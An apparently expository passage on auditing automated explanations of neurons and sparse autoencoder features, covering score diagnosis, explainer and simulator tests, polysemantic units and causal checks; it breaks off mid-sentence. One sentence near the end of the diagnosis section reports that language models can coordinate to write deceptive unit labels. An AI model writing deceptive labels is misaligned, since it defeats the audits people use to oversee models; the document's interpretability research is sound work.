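If three factors are each 1 in 100, their product is one in a million, and estimating them takes far fewer texts than finding the event directly. At each step, new texts start as variations on the texts that have activated the unit most so far. Units seem well suited to this because their activity comes in degrees. But if a "recipes" unit is equally active on recipes and explosives, no activity threshold separates the two, so a search for higher activity would mostly find more recipes. The method would work better for a unit that responds most strongly to its rare inputs, as long as some texts with intermediate activity lead up to them.

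Extrapolation has a similar weakness. To rely less on the assumption that future queries will resemble past ones, Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts in real time during deployment. They would track the highest probability of an unwanted behaviour on any query so far, as a sign of how close the model is to producing it. For units, an auditor could log every real query on which an important unit is active but its label doesn't fit. This would reveal mismatches nobody had anticipated, on the texts that matter. But the first example would appear only after deployment, too late for an audit that has to decide whether to release the model.

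## Finding out whether a low score is the explainer's fault

When an explanation scores low, the auditor needs to know whether more work would produce a better one. There are four possible causes. In this invented example, a unit is active on sarcasm:

| Cause | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The explainer missed the pattern | The top excerpts are sarcastic restaurant reviews, and the explainer writes "restaurant reviews" |
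| The simulator misapplied a good explanation | The explanation is "sarcasm", but the simulator takes "Oh, lovely, more rain" literally |
| The scoring sample was poor | The excerpts contain almost no sarcasm |
| No short description exists | The unit is also active on tide tables, chess moves and a dozen other subjects |

(Brain recordings add measurement noise as a fifth cause, but a network's activations are almost exactly repeatable.)

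Let $R(E,s)$ be the score that explanation $E$ would get with simulator $s$ on unlimited text, and $\hat R(E,s)$ its score on the actual sample. Let $E^*$ be the best short explanation and $s^*$ a simulator that applies every explanation correctly. The shortfall from a perfect score is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
1-\hat R(E,s) ={}& \underbrace{1-R(E^*,s^*)}_{\text{no short description}} + \underbrace{R(E^*,s^*)-R(E,s^*)}_{\text{explainer}} \\
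&+ \underbrace{R(E,s^*)-R(E,s)}_{\text{simulator}} + \underbrace{R(E,s)-\hat R(E,s)}_{\text{sample}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a unit scores 0.15, and the three unknown values are $R(E^*,s^*)=0.70$, $R(E,s^*)=0.35$ and $R(E,s)=0.20$. The score is 0.85 short of a perfect 1, and the unit accounts for 0.30 of that, the explainer for 0.35, the simulator for 0.15 and the sample for 0.05. The auditor sees only the 0.15, but can learn about each contribution by changing one thing at a time. For example, scoring the same explanation on new samples gives an idea of how much the sample contributes.

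If a short explanation scores 0.6 on fresh text, and the simulator uses it to make its predictions, then the unit has a fairly good short description. A low score can't prove that the unit lacks one, because there may be a better explanation that nobody has written.

### Units with a known description

An auditor can test an explainer on artificial units with known descriptions, so that any failure is due to the explainer rather than the unit. Singh and colleagues built 54 such units to test SASC, each based on a phrase such as "related to math". An embedding model turned the phrase and the input text into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the unit responded more strongly the closer the two lists were. SASC had to recover the phrase from the unit's responses alone.

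The last column of the table shows how often the helper model found the right description by summarising the top phrases, without testing candidates on new sentences.

| Condition | Full SASC | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from text on the unit's subject | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the unit's responses | 68% | 46% |

The noise had three times the standard deviation of the unit's normal responses. Testing several candidates partly made up for the damage. Replacing GPT-3 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made little difference, with 87% correct when Llama 2 wrote the summaries and 85% when it wrote the test sentences. A poor corpus therefore did more harm than this change of model. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the 67% is too high, because the random dataset came from the same collection as the descriptions.

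OpenAI's neuron puzzles serve the same purpose on a smaller scale, and Bills and colleagues credit a colleague with providing a human baseline for them. Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to compare prompt formats. They collected three explanations per format and checked each against the correct answer. There are only 19 puzzles, and later researchers have used them as worked examples in explainer prompts, so they are no longer a fair test for an explainer already exposed to the answers.

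*FIND* (2023) is a larger benchmark of functions with known descriptions. It introduced an agent that chooses inputs, runs the function on them and updates its hypotheses. It tested both this agent and explainers that only receive ready-made examples on the same functions. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a similar agent for image models. On artificial units, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of a single-step method, and slightly preferred them to explanations by people with the same tools.

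Singh and colleagues started with a phrase and built a unit to match it, so their tests measure how often a method finds a short description when one exists. Natural units form during training without being matched to a phrase, so the results don't show how often they have short descriptions.

The difference matters when a method fails on a natural unit. Suppose a method finds a short description for 88% of the units that have one and never accepts a wrong description. If half of all natural units have a short description, there is still an 11% chance that a unit on which the method fails has one. If 90% of natural units have one, the chance is 52%. With a success rate of 67%, as with the poor corpus, the two figures rise to 25% and 75%. Tests on artificial units can measure the success rate, but not the share of natural units that have a short description. The measured success rate may also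 be too high for natural units, because "related to math" is probably easier to recover than the pattern behind the "days of the week" neuron that was also active on "on Facebook".

### Human explanations

For natural units, an auditor can compare the scores of the explainer's explanations with those of explanations written by a skilled person. In GPT-2 XL, human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, so the low scores were partly due to GPT-4. But the human explanations also scored low, which could mean that many of the neurons have no short description, or that the simulator couldn't apply good explanations.

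By October 2024, automatic explanations were scoring higher than human ones. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the interpretability lab Transluce explained all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. For 100 random neurons, they compared their explainer with one of their own researchers, who had consistently scored highest in a trial of four experts. On fresh text, the automatic explanations had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the researcher's.

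The comparison was uneven because the explainer could choose the best of 25 attempts per neuron, while the researcher made about three attempts and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. Both sides selected explanations by their simulation scores on other text, so the result shows which side was better at writing explanations that work with this simulator, not which side understood the neurons better.

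The explainer and the researcher tended to score low on the same neurons, as one would expect if some neurons are hard to describe. But both saw the same excerpts, and their explanations were scored using the same simulator, so the excerpts or the simulator could also have lowered both scores. For sparse autoencoder features, EleutherAI found that language models and people wrote similar explanations, which suggests that a human baseline adds less information than it did in 2023.

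### Explainers with more attempts, training or tools

If the explainer is the main problem, better explainers should raise scores a lot. In the OpenAI experiments, scores rose only slowly as the explainer grew, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise the explanation using the neuron's activity on them.

The same explainer can do much better on another attempt. Choi and colleagues show five explanations that one explainer wrote for the same neuron. Four scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The other listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. An auditor who asked only once would probably have thought the neuron had no short description.

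The format of the evidence can affect an explanation as much as chance does. Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4 the top excerpts for one neuron in several formats. Most of the explanations correctly mentioned words ending in "amy", but one format led GPT-4 to answer "adjectives related to texture".

With more attempts, the average score of the best one follows a predictable curve. Choi and colleagues fitted a power law that levels off, which has the form

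$$\bar r(k) \approx r_\infty - b\,k^{-c},$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts and $r_\infty$ is the ceiling. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 attempts correctly predicted the averages for up to 50. Most of the gain came from the first few extra attempts.

Choi and colleagues trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. The untrained explainer would have needed 150 attempts to match the score the trained one reached with 50. Training also raised the fitted ceiling. When they trained a smaller model on the trained explainer's best output, the ceiling rose again, though by much less.

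(Choosing the best of many attempts can also reward explanations that happen to suit the scoring text. In this case the effect was small. The selected explanations scored only 0.04 lower on average on text that had played no part in the selection.)

More recent explainers run their own experiments. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose four explanations of a sparse autoencoder feature, write text to test each one, measure the feature's activity and revise. They compared the results with explanations from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, that GPT-5 wrote in a single step from the same kind of top excerpts. Any gain should therefore come from the experiments and not from a stronger model. The table averages the published results for four layers, with ten features per layer.

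| Subject model | Generative accuracy, one step | Generative accuracy, agent | Predictive accuracy, one step | Predictive accuracy, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Generative accuracy measures whether text written from the explanation activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on held-out text. Generative accuracy roughly doubled, but predictive accuracy rose much less. In the deepest layer tested, predictive accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.68 for all three models, even with the agent.

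One reason for the difference is that the agent practises the task that generative accuracy measures. It can often do better by narrowing an explanation. Neuronpedia described one Qwen feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the agent found that the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" and changed the explanation to "can't". Here the one-step explanation was wrong and the explainer was at fault. Narrowing an explanation reduces false predictions, but it can't help predict activity that the original explanation missed.

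In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let several language models refine an explanation up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven measures. A refined version came first for 64% of the features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But a refined version would come first 80% of the time by chance if the original and four refined versions were equally good. The win rates also don't measure how much better the winning version was.

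The individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original explanation described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and the refined versions all added that the text was informal French. For another feature, explanations as different as code with equations and medical research scored about equally well, and the agent reported the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one. Most improvements appeared in the first or second round. When the original explanation still ranked first, the feature was typically poorly defined or polysemantic.

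The agent in *From Input to Output* also revises explanations after experiments, and it stores successful strategies for use on later features. Reusing strategies could save a lot of work in a large dictionary, but a flawed one could lead the agent to repeat the same mistake on many features.

### Isolating the simulator

An auditor can measure how much of a low score is due to the simulator by having a person predict the activity from the same explanation and text. If the person scores 0.6 and the simulator scores 0.2, the explanation was much better than the simulator's score suggested. Atkinson and Feucht report that in the OpenAI experiments, larger simulators did better but were still worse than people.

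Swapping simulators requires less human work. Choi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained for the task. When they replaced it with a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for it, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for the automatic explanations and from 0.55 to 0.34 for the human ones. Changing the simulator thus lowered the averages by more than 0.2, while the averages for human and automatic explanations differed by about 0.05 under either simulator.

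A simulator can also fail for technical reasons. The trained simulator couldn't score explanations that mentioned special tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, until Choi and colleagues extended its vocabulary. Units that respond to such markers could be important in a safety audit, and a simulator with this problem would give correct explanations of them low scores.

A new simulator can score higher without applying the explanation better, because it may have learned which tokens tend to be active regardless of the explanation. Chen trained a small scorer on stored excerpts, and the same architecture trained without explanations reached 83% of the first scorer's score. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can bypass explanations in the related task of predicting a model's outputs from explanations of its behaviour.

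An auditor can detect this by shuffling the explanations, so that each unit gets one written for another unit. Chen did this for 49 sparse autoencoder features, using ordinary text in which the position of a token gave almost nothing away:

| Simulator | Correct explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Open model with 8 billion parameters | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both simulators used the explanations, because their scores fell almost to zero without the right ones. Jev scored higher than the smaller model with the same explanations, so at least part of the smaller model's shortfall was due to its own limitations.

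Chen also split the correlation into two parts, one for telling excerpts apart and one for telling tokens apart within an excerpt:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{u\,\hat u} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-u)(1-\hat u)} .$$

$r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' average activities and the average predictions for them, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the activities' and the predictions' deviations from those averages. $u$ is the share of the variance in the real activity that lies between excerpts, and $\hat u$ is the same share for the predictions. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored higher than GPT-4 mostly because it was better at telling excerpts apart. A simulator with a higher score may therefore be no better at finding the right words within an excerpt, which matters if the explanation is about one particular word.

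The simulator also shouldn't infer more from an explanation than a person would. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models as explainer and simulator, and choosing a simulator that makes the predictions a person would make. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn connections between wording and activity that no human reader would recognise. An explanation could then score well and still mislead the auditor. OpenAI checked for a similar problem in 2023 and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

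### Expert diagnosis

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) diagnosed all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each explained every feature. For each feature they inspected, three interpretability researchers looked for a pattern in up to 20 activating examples and compared it with the explanations. They blamed the explainers if they saw a pattern that the explanations lacked, and the feature if they saw no coherent pattern. Each researcher gave a final diagnosis for about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest.

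By this count, the explanations were good for 45% to 51% of the features. The explainers missed a pattern in only 5% to 9%, and the other 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. The explainers were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. None of these was a leading model by 2026, so one might have expected them to miss more patterns.

These percentages depend heavily on the classifier. On features that Kim and colleagues rechecked more slowly, the researchers' own labels had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. These features were unusually hard for a classifier, so it may do better on the rest. In the hand-written labels, "no coherent pattern" was also more common than a missed pattern, by 61 judgements to 20, but the researchers mostly inspected typical or ambiguous features rather than a random sample.

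"No coherent pattern" also means only that a person didn't see one, usually after looking for about a minute. One researcher first rejected the explanation "missing" for a feature because few examples seemed to match, then noticed phrases like "citation omitted" and accepted it. Another wanted to test an idea by typing in new text, but the software didn't allow it. Kim and colleagues add that polysemantic features may need their own category, since having several clear meanings is different from having no pattern.

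An easier way to get a clue is to compare the explanation's scores under different methods. If it has a high detection score and a low fuzzing score, the explainer has probably identified the kind of passage but missed which tokens matter. It then makes sense to request a new explanation that focuses on the tokens before attributing the low score to the unit.

All of these tests require an explainer the auditor can trust, because language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels (Lermen and colleagues, 2025, cited by Kim and colleagues).

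### When better explainers stop helping

Suppose an auditor tries five explainers, each stronger than the one before, and their best scores for a unit are 0.15, 0.24, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30. A sixth explainer of the same kind would probably not help much. The plateau also makes it less likely that the low score is the explainer's fault, especially if the same explainers do well on artificial units of similar difficulty. But the plateau wouldn't prove that the unit has no short description.

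All five explainers may have read the same excerpts. If the excerpts contain "can't" but no other contractions, no explainer can tell from them whether the unit responds only to "can't" or to contractions in general. This is a real limitation, since Han and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote better explanations when it could run experiments than when it only read examples. An auditor should therefore vary the evidence as well as the explainer.

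The plateau could also come from the simulator. If the simulator can't detect sarcasm, the explanation "sarcasm" will score low no matter who writes it. Using a different simulator, or a person in its place, would reveal this.

A different method can sometimes exceed the best score that one method can reach. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, more attempts by the untrained explainer would have approached a limit that the trained explainer could exceed. Using a more capable explainer may not help either. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal features did so better than other models, even more capable ones. Five increasingly capable outside models could therefore all miss something that the subject model could learn to describe.

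OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. The scores of explainers trained on human text might then all level off at a similar low value, even though the neuron has one consistent function. An auditor who had only the scores could not easily tell such a neuron from a polysemantic one.

A plateau is most informative if the auditor has varied the excerpts, allowed experiments, swapped the simulator and hidden some artificial units among the real ones. If the artificial units then score 0.8 and the real unit stays at 0.3, the most likely remaining explanation is that no short description fits the real unit well. The strongest explainer in the experiments described here was GPT-5. Much stronger models are now available, so units that the 2025 explainers couldn't explain well are worth another attempt.

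## Finding out whether the unit has a short description at all

If a score stays at 0.3 whatever the auditor does to improve the explainer, the problem is probably in the unit. A unit can be hard to describe briefly for at least three reasons.

The unit may be polysemantic, in which case its only description is a list. *What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an image-model neuron that is active on both cats and cars. If the neuron tracks a single idea, such as sleekness, other sleek things should activate it too. The post therefore suggests generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and looking for snakes and ferrets among them. Researchers who ran experiments like this found only cats and cars.

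The unit may also track a single concept that people have no word for, a possibility OpenAI raised in 2023. People might still recognise the concept when they see it. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested recognition without words in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. For each unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, they arranged images from one end of the unit's range to the other. Their 22 participants saw this series and a shuffled version, and had to pick the one with a coherent progression. Anyone who could do this had noticed what was changing, even if they could not name it. An auditor could use the same test with passages of text sorted by a unit's activity.

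Finally, the unit may be one part of a pattern spread over many units. If a model represents weapons as a combination of 50 neurons, each neuron carries a small part of that concept and of many others, so it may have no short description of its own.

Labelling methods may not show when a unit has no short description. SASC, for example, assumes that one exists, so it returns a single phrase even for a unit with five unrelated meanings, and that phrase may score highly.

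### Letting the description grow

To distinguish these cases, an auditor can allow the description more and more clauses and watch the score on fresh text. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 10 on five subjects and 0 on everything else. The subjects are tide tables, chess moves, knitting patterns, wedding speeches and the Latin names of plants, and each makes up one token in a thousand. With a perfect simulator and unlimited text, a description that covers $k$ of the five subjects has a correlation of about $\sqrt{k/5}$:

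| Description | Simulation score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| "tide tables" | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| "tide tables or chess moves" | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| All five subjects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first clause scores 0.45, three times the GPT-2 XL average, but this makes it look better than it is, because it covers only a fifth of what the neuron does. The variance explained is easier to interpret because it rises by 0.20 with each clause until the list is complete.

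The meanings of a real unit differ in strength and frequency. If wedding speeches raised the neuron only to 5, their clause would add a quarter as much to the score as each of the others. A rare sixth meaning, such as instructions for making explosives, would add almost nothing, so the test could appear finished while the most important clause was still missing.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applies this idea to image models. Its method describes each neuron by several concepts with weights. If $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$, the predicted activity is

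$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x).$$

The method tests promising concepts one at a time. It adds a concept to the description only if doing so raises the correlation on separate images by more than 0.02, up to a limit of ten concepts. For one neuron in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The neuron also responds to dogs and similar animals, but more weakly. Earlier methods missed this weaker response because they looked at only the strongest ones.

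The table gives averages for neurons in the late layers of five models. The last column is for the best of the earlier methods, which give each neuron a single description.

| Image model | Concepts per neuron | Correlation | Correlation with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 6.1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
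| ViT-L/32 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The correlation at least doubled in every model, but the extra concepts may not explain all of the increase. The new method fits the neuron's whole range of activity, while the earlier ones focus on the strongest responses. It also chose its concepts with a model closely related to the simulator. With a less closely related simulator, the ResNet-50 correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.30, a smaller but still large gain.

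Even the longer descriptions, with a correlation of 0.38, explain only about 14% of the variance in activity. In a simpler version of the method with a fixed number of concepts, the average score for ResNet-50 still rose when a fifth concept was added, from 0.355 to 0.377. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed the method, say better explanations and simulators would help, but think much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

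Description length alone is a poor guide to whether a neuron is simple. Descriptions for the two ViT models contain fewer than two concepts per neuron, but Oikarinen and Weng think that most of these neurons are either clear enough for a single concept or so hard to describe that no further concept improves the score. VGG-16 has the highest average score and the longest descriptions, which they take as a sign of polysemantic neurons.

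### Counting the meanings

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the activity of a language model's neuron into separate meanings and explains each one. GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations from the excerpts that activate the neuron most, then breaks them into single conditions. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar conditions. GPT-4o then revises one explanation from each group up to five times, using the explanation's simulation score as feedback.

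Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They counted between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the explanations raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The version without revision used the same groups, so this gain doesn't show whether splitting a neuron into several meanings helps. These neurons may also be unrepresentative because they are active so often.

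The examples also suggest caution about the counts. An earlier method gives one Llama neuron a single explanation, that it is active on the names of certain American cities (Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono). "College towns" would cover all eight. *NeuronScope* instead gives the neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two, so these are three guesses at how broad one meaning is. Another neuron has six meanings, at least five of which concern fragments of program code.

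An auditor should therefore check that the meanings are separate before counting them. For the college-town neuron, the auditor could run the model on towns without a university. If the neuron is inactive on those towns, the broadest of the three descriptions is wrong, and "college towns" remains a good candidate.

All of these counts depend on having text that activates the neuron. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), uses only the model's weights. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the weights for the model's vocabulary gives one number for every token. For a neuron with one coherent concept, a few of these numbers tend to be extreme while most are close to zero, a pattern called high kurtosis. ROTATE looks for rotations of the neuron's weights that maximize kurtosis, and each resulting direction is a candidate for one of the neuron's meanings. This could suit an auditor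 who is worried about rare inputs, because the method doesn't need a corpus that contains them. But it can reveal a meaning only if that meaning is clearly connected to particular tokens, which is more likely for "rifle" than for a request disguised as fiction.

### When a description is no longer short

A description of any unit can score close to 1 on the text it was written from if it has enough clauses. At the extreme, it could list every passage that activates the unit. OpenAI's experiments used something similar as a comparison, a table of a neuron's average activity on each token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so such a table is too long to use as a label.

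A list like this also doesn't help with new text. A list of a thousand known recipes, unlike the label "recipes", can't be used to predict the unit's response to a recipe that isn't on it. The argument for trusting a label on untested inputs was that a short rule is unlikely to fit a wide range of evidence by accident. Each clause that an auditor adds to repair a past error weakens that argument, because a long enough list could fit almost any unit.

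Long descriptions are also hard to understand. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes neurons with logical formulas such as "cat or dog" and covers a broader range of their activity than earlier methods. According to Oikarinen and Weng, it uses a separate formula for each of five activity ranges, so each neuron's description contains 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways.

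There is no exact number of clauses at which a description stops being short. The five clauses for the invented neuron are readable, and an auditor can test each of them separately. A unit that needs 40 clauses probably has no short description, especially if the fortieth adds as much as the tenth. The auditor should set a limit in advance and score every length on fresh text. The auditor can also fit the same number of clauses written for other units. If these borrowed clauses raise the score almost as much, most of the improvement comes from the fitting.

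### Changing the unit

The other main test keeps the explainer and simulator and gives them a different unit from the same layer. OpenAI's search for explainable directions is the best-known example. The search starts with a random direction $v$, whose activity is $v\cdot\phi(x)$, and repeats two steps:

1. Write an explanation $E$ of the direction and have the simulator predict its activity, $\hat a_E(x)$.
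2. Keep those predictions fixed and change $v$ to increase the correlation $r(v) = \mathrm{corr}\big(v\cdot\phi(x),\, \hat a_E(x)\big)$.

Atkinson and Feucht explain that the second step works because the correlation is a smooth function of $v$ once the predictions are fixed, so its gradient shows how to adjust each weight. In layer 10, the directions' average top-and-random score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The directions' average is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons OpenAI had explained.

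Since the same explainer and simulator do well on other units in this layer, the layer's neurons must be hard to describe, at least for these models. The result doesn't show whether a particular neuron is polysemantic, responds to something we have no words for, or is part of a pattern spread across many neurons.

A high score also doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses the directions. If a layer contains enough information to distinguish cheese from other subjects, a search that starts from the phrase "text about cheese" can probably find a matching direction, even if no later layer uses it. OpenAI started with random directions, but every step moved them towards whatever phrase the explainer had proposed, so a high score isn't independent evidence that the directions represent the model's own concepts.

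Searching for a direction could also lead to overfitting. A direction in a layer of 6,400 neurons has 6,400 adjustable weights, ten times the number of tokens in an ordinary OpenAI scoring sample. A search could therefore match almost any set of predictions on a sample of that size, so only a score on text not used in the search would be meaningful.

However, neurons are not arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer, replacing each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The number of distinct visual concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, probably because the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions. OpenAI found that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores. *Language Model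 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a language model computes its output, though a neuron that is useful for tracing can still be hard to label.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several concepts even if the model has enough neurons for all of them, because the concepts may lie along directions that don't line up with the neurons. A rotation would fix that. But the model may also represent a concept non-linearly, for example by a combination of values that no weighted sum can pick out, and then no change of direction would produce a clean unit.

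### Sparse autoencoder features as a remedy

Sparse autoencoders avoid the circularity of OpenAI's search because their training doesn't use explanations. If their features score higher than neurons, training has produced describable units without selecting for them. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used OpenAI's scoring method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the two layers it highlights, the learned features outscored every alternative tested, though some of its comparisons favour the features only when top and random excerpts are scored separately.

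High scores don't prove that features reflect anything the model learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and some of the features had automatic interpretability scores close to those from trained models. Some patterns in text survive a pass through a random network. An auditor can run the same control to see how much of a score comes from patterns in the text.

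The autoencoder's description of a layer is also incomplete. Each list of activations is the sum of what the autoencoder rebuilds and a residue:

$$\phi(x) = \hat\phi(x) + e(x).$$

The feature labels describe only $\hat\phi(x)$. The residue $e(x)$ has no labels, but it also affects the model's output. Rare concepts are likely to end up in the residue. Training minimises the average error, and failing to represent a concept that appears in one text in a million adds almost nothing to that average, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to give that concept a feature.

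A bigger dictionary leaves less residue but causes feature splitting, in which a "weapons" feature in a small dictionary is replaced by separate features for rifles, swords and nerve gas in a larger one. Each new label may be short and accurate, but the auditor now has to find all the pieces, and the general feature may be missing. The description of how the model represents weapons is again a list, now spread over many features. Features also become less reliable detectors of their own concepts as dictionaries grow.

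Paulo and colleagues ran two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text. In the smaller one, about 10% of the 16,000 features were active fewer than 200 times. In the larger one, about 30% of the 131,000 features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. They suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data. When they used text closer to that data, only 1% of the features stayed inactive. An auditor who used only the web text would have no activations on which to base labels for roughly 20,000 features.

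Some active features are also hard to describe. One in Gemma 2 9B has a short description in terms of its output, which is that it makes the model produce words connected with reputation. But Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was 0.6, not much better than guessing. It is active where words about reputation are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text.

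### What is lost by explaining neurons one at a time

Even good labels for individual neurons may explain little about a layer as a whole. Dey and colleagues call an explanation complete if it accurately reflects what the network does, and they argue that explaining neurons one by one sacrifices completeness. They compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. In one layer, they needed 2,782 neurons to account for 80% of the variance, compared with 42 principal components.

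Part of this gap is guaranteed mathematically, because no other set of 42 directions can account for more of the variance than the first 42 principal components. Its size is still informative, because it shows how many of the neurons vary together. The other results were less predictable. In most layers, removing the largest components damaged accuracy more than removing the most variable neurons did, and participants found the components easier to interpret on average in every layer.

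Principal components would be a poor choice for an audit, though. They rank directions by variance, and a rare input contributes very little variance, so the direction an auditor needs could come last. They can also miss simple attributes. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial image filters that differed only in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis failed to recover the angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require its directions to be at right angles, recovered all three attributes, and two other methods recovered none. The concepts an auditor finds can therefore depend on the method.

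The argument about completeness applies to any audit that keeps only units with high scores. Well under 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have a simulation score of at least 0.8, so an auditor could understand all of those neurons and still know very little about the model.

### Combining the two tests

We learn more by both lengthening the description and changing the unit than by doing only one. The table assumes that descriptions are scored on fresh text and that the explainer does well on artificial units.

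| Pattern of results | Likeliest diagnosis | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One clause scores high, and more clauses add almost nothing | The unit has a short description | A second meaning too rare to affect the score |
| A few clauses each add a lot, and then the score levels off near 1 | The unit is polysemantic | One concept without a name that covers all the clauses |
| Each of many clauses adds a little, while directions or features in the same layer score high | The unit is part of a pattern spread over many units | A polysemantic unit with dozens of meanings |
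| Extra clauses hardly help, but people can tell sorted passages from shuffled ones | The unit tracks a concept without a word | An explainer that missed an existing word |
| Extra clauses hardly help, and people see no order, while other units in the layer score high | Unclear | A spread pattern, a very complex rule, or a unit like the "reputation" feature |
| Neurons, directions and autoencoder features in the layer all score low | The simulator or the scoring text is at fault | Concepts that the layer represents non-linearly |

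A high-scoring list leaves open whether the unit has a short description, because nobody can check every idea that might unite the clauses. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that is active on military ships, military aircraft and bald eagles. It could be polysemantic, or it could respond to things associated with the United States. An auditor could test it with pictures of the Statue of Liberty and of other countries' warships. If the neuron ignored the statue and responded to all the warships, the United States explanation would be wrong, but another unifying idea might still be right.

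Units that score low at every length are even harder to classify, because wordless concepts, spread patterns and complex rules can all produce the same scores. The sorting test may identify some of the wordless concepts, but a failed test proves little if the participants saw too few passages or lacked the relevant expertise. An auditor should list such a unit as unlabelled and not treat its low score as evidence that it is harmless.

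## Checking what the unit causes, not only what activates it

Even a label that perfectly describes what activates a unit doesn't describe what the unit causes. The full-stop neuron described by Bills and colleagues might capitalise the next word or count sentences. Reading more text wouldn't show which, because a full stop, a new sentence and a capital letter nearly always occur together. An auditor has to change the neuron's activity and observe the effect. If raising the activity in the middle of a sentence makes the model capitalise the next word, the neuron probably controls capitals. If it makes the model overcount the sentences in a paragraph, the neuron is probably part of a counter.

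Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a more general version of this point. Records of a unit's activity and the model's output cover only the activation patterns that occurred. Two networks could behave identically on all of those patterns and still respond differently when the activations are changed in a direction in which they never varied, so the records can't determine the size or sign of that change's effect. In the experiments, nearly all of a typical change to a feature lay in such directions. This was almost inevitable with at most eleven prompts per group, and a larger sample would leave fewer such directions.

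In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how their activity varies with the answer. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability, but setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often such rankings are wrong.

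They recommend estimating the effect from the model's gradients:

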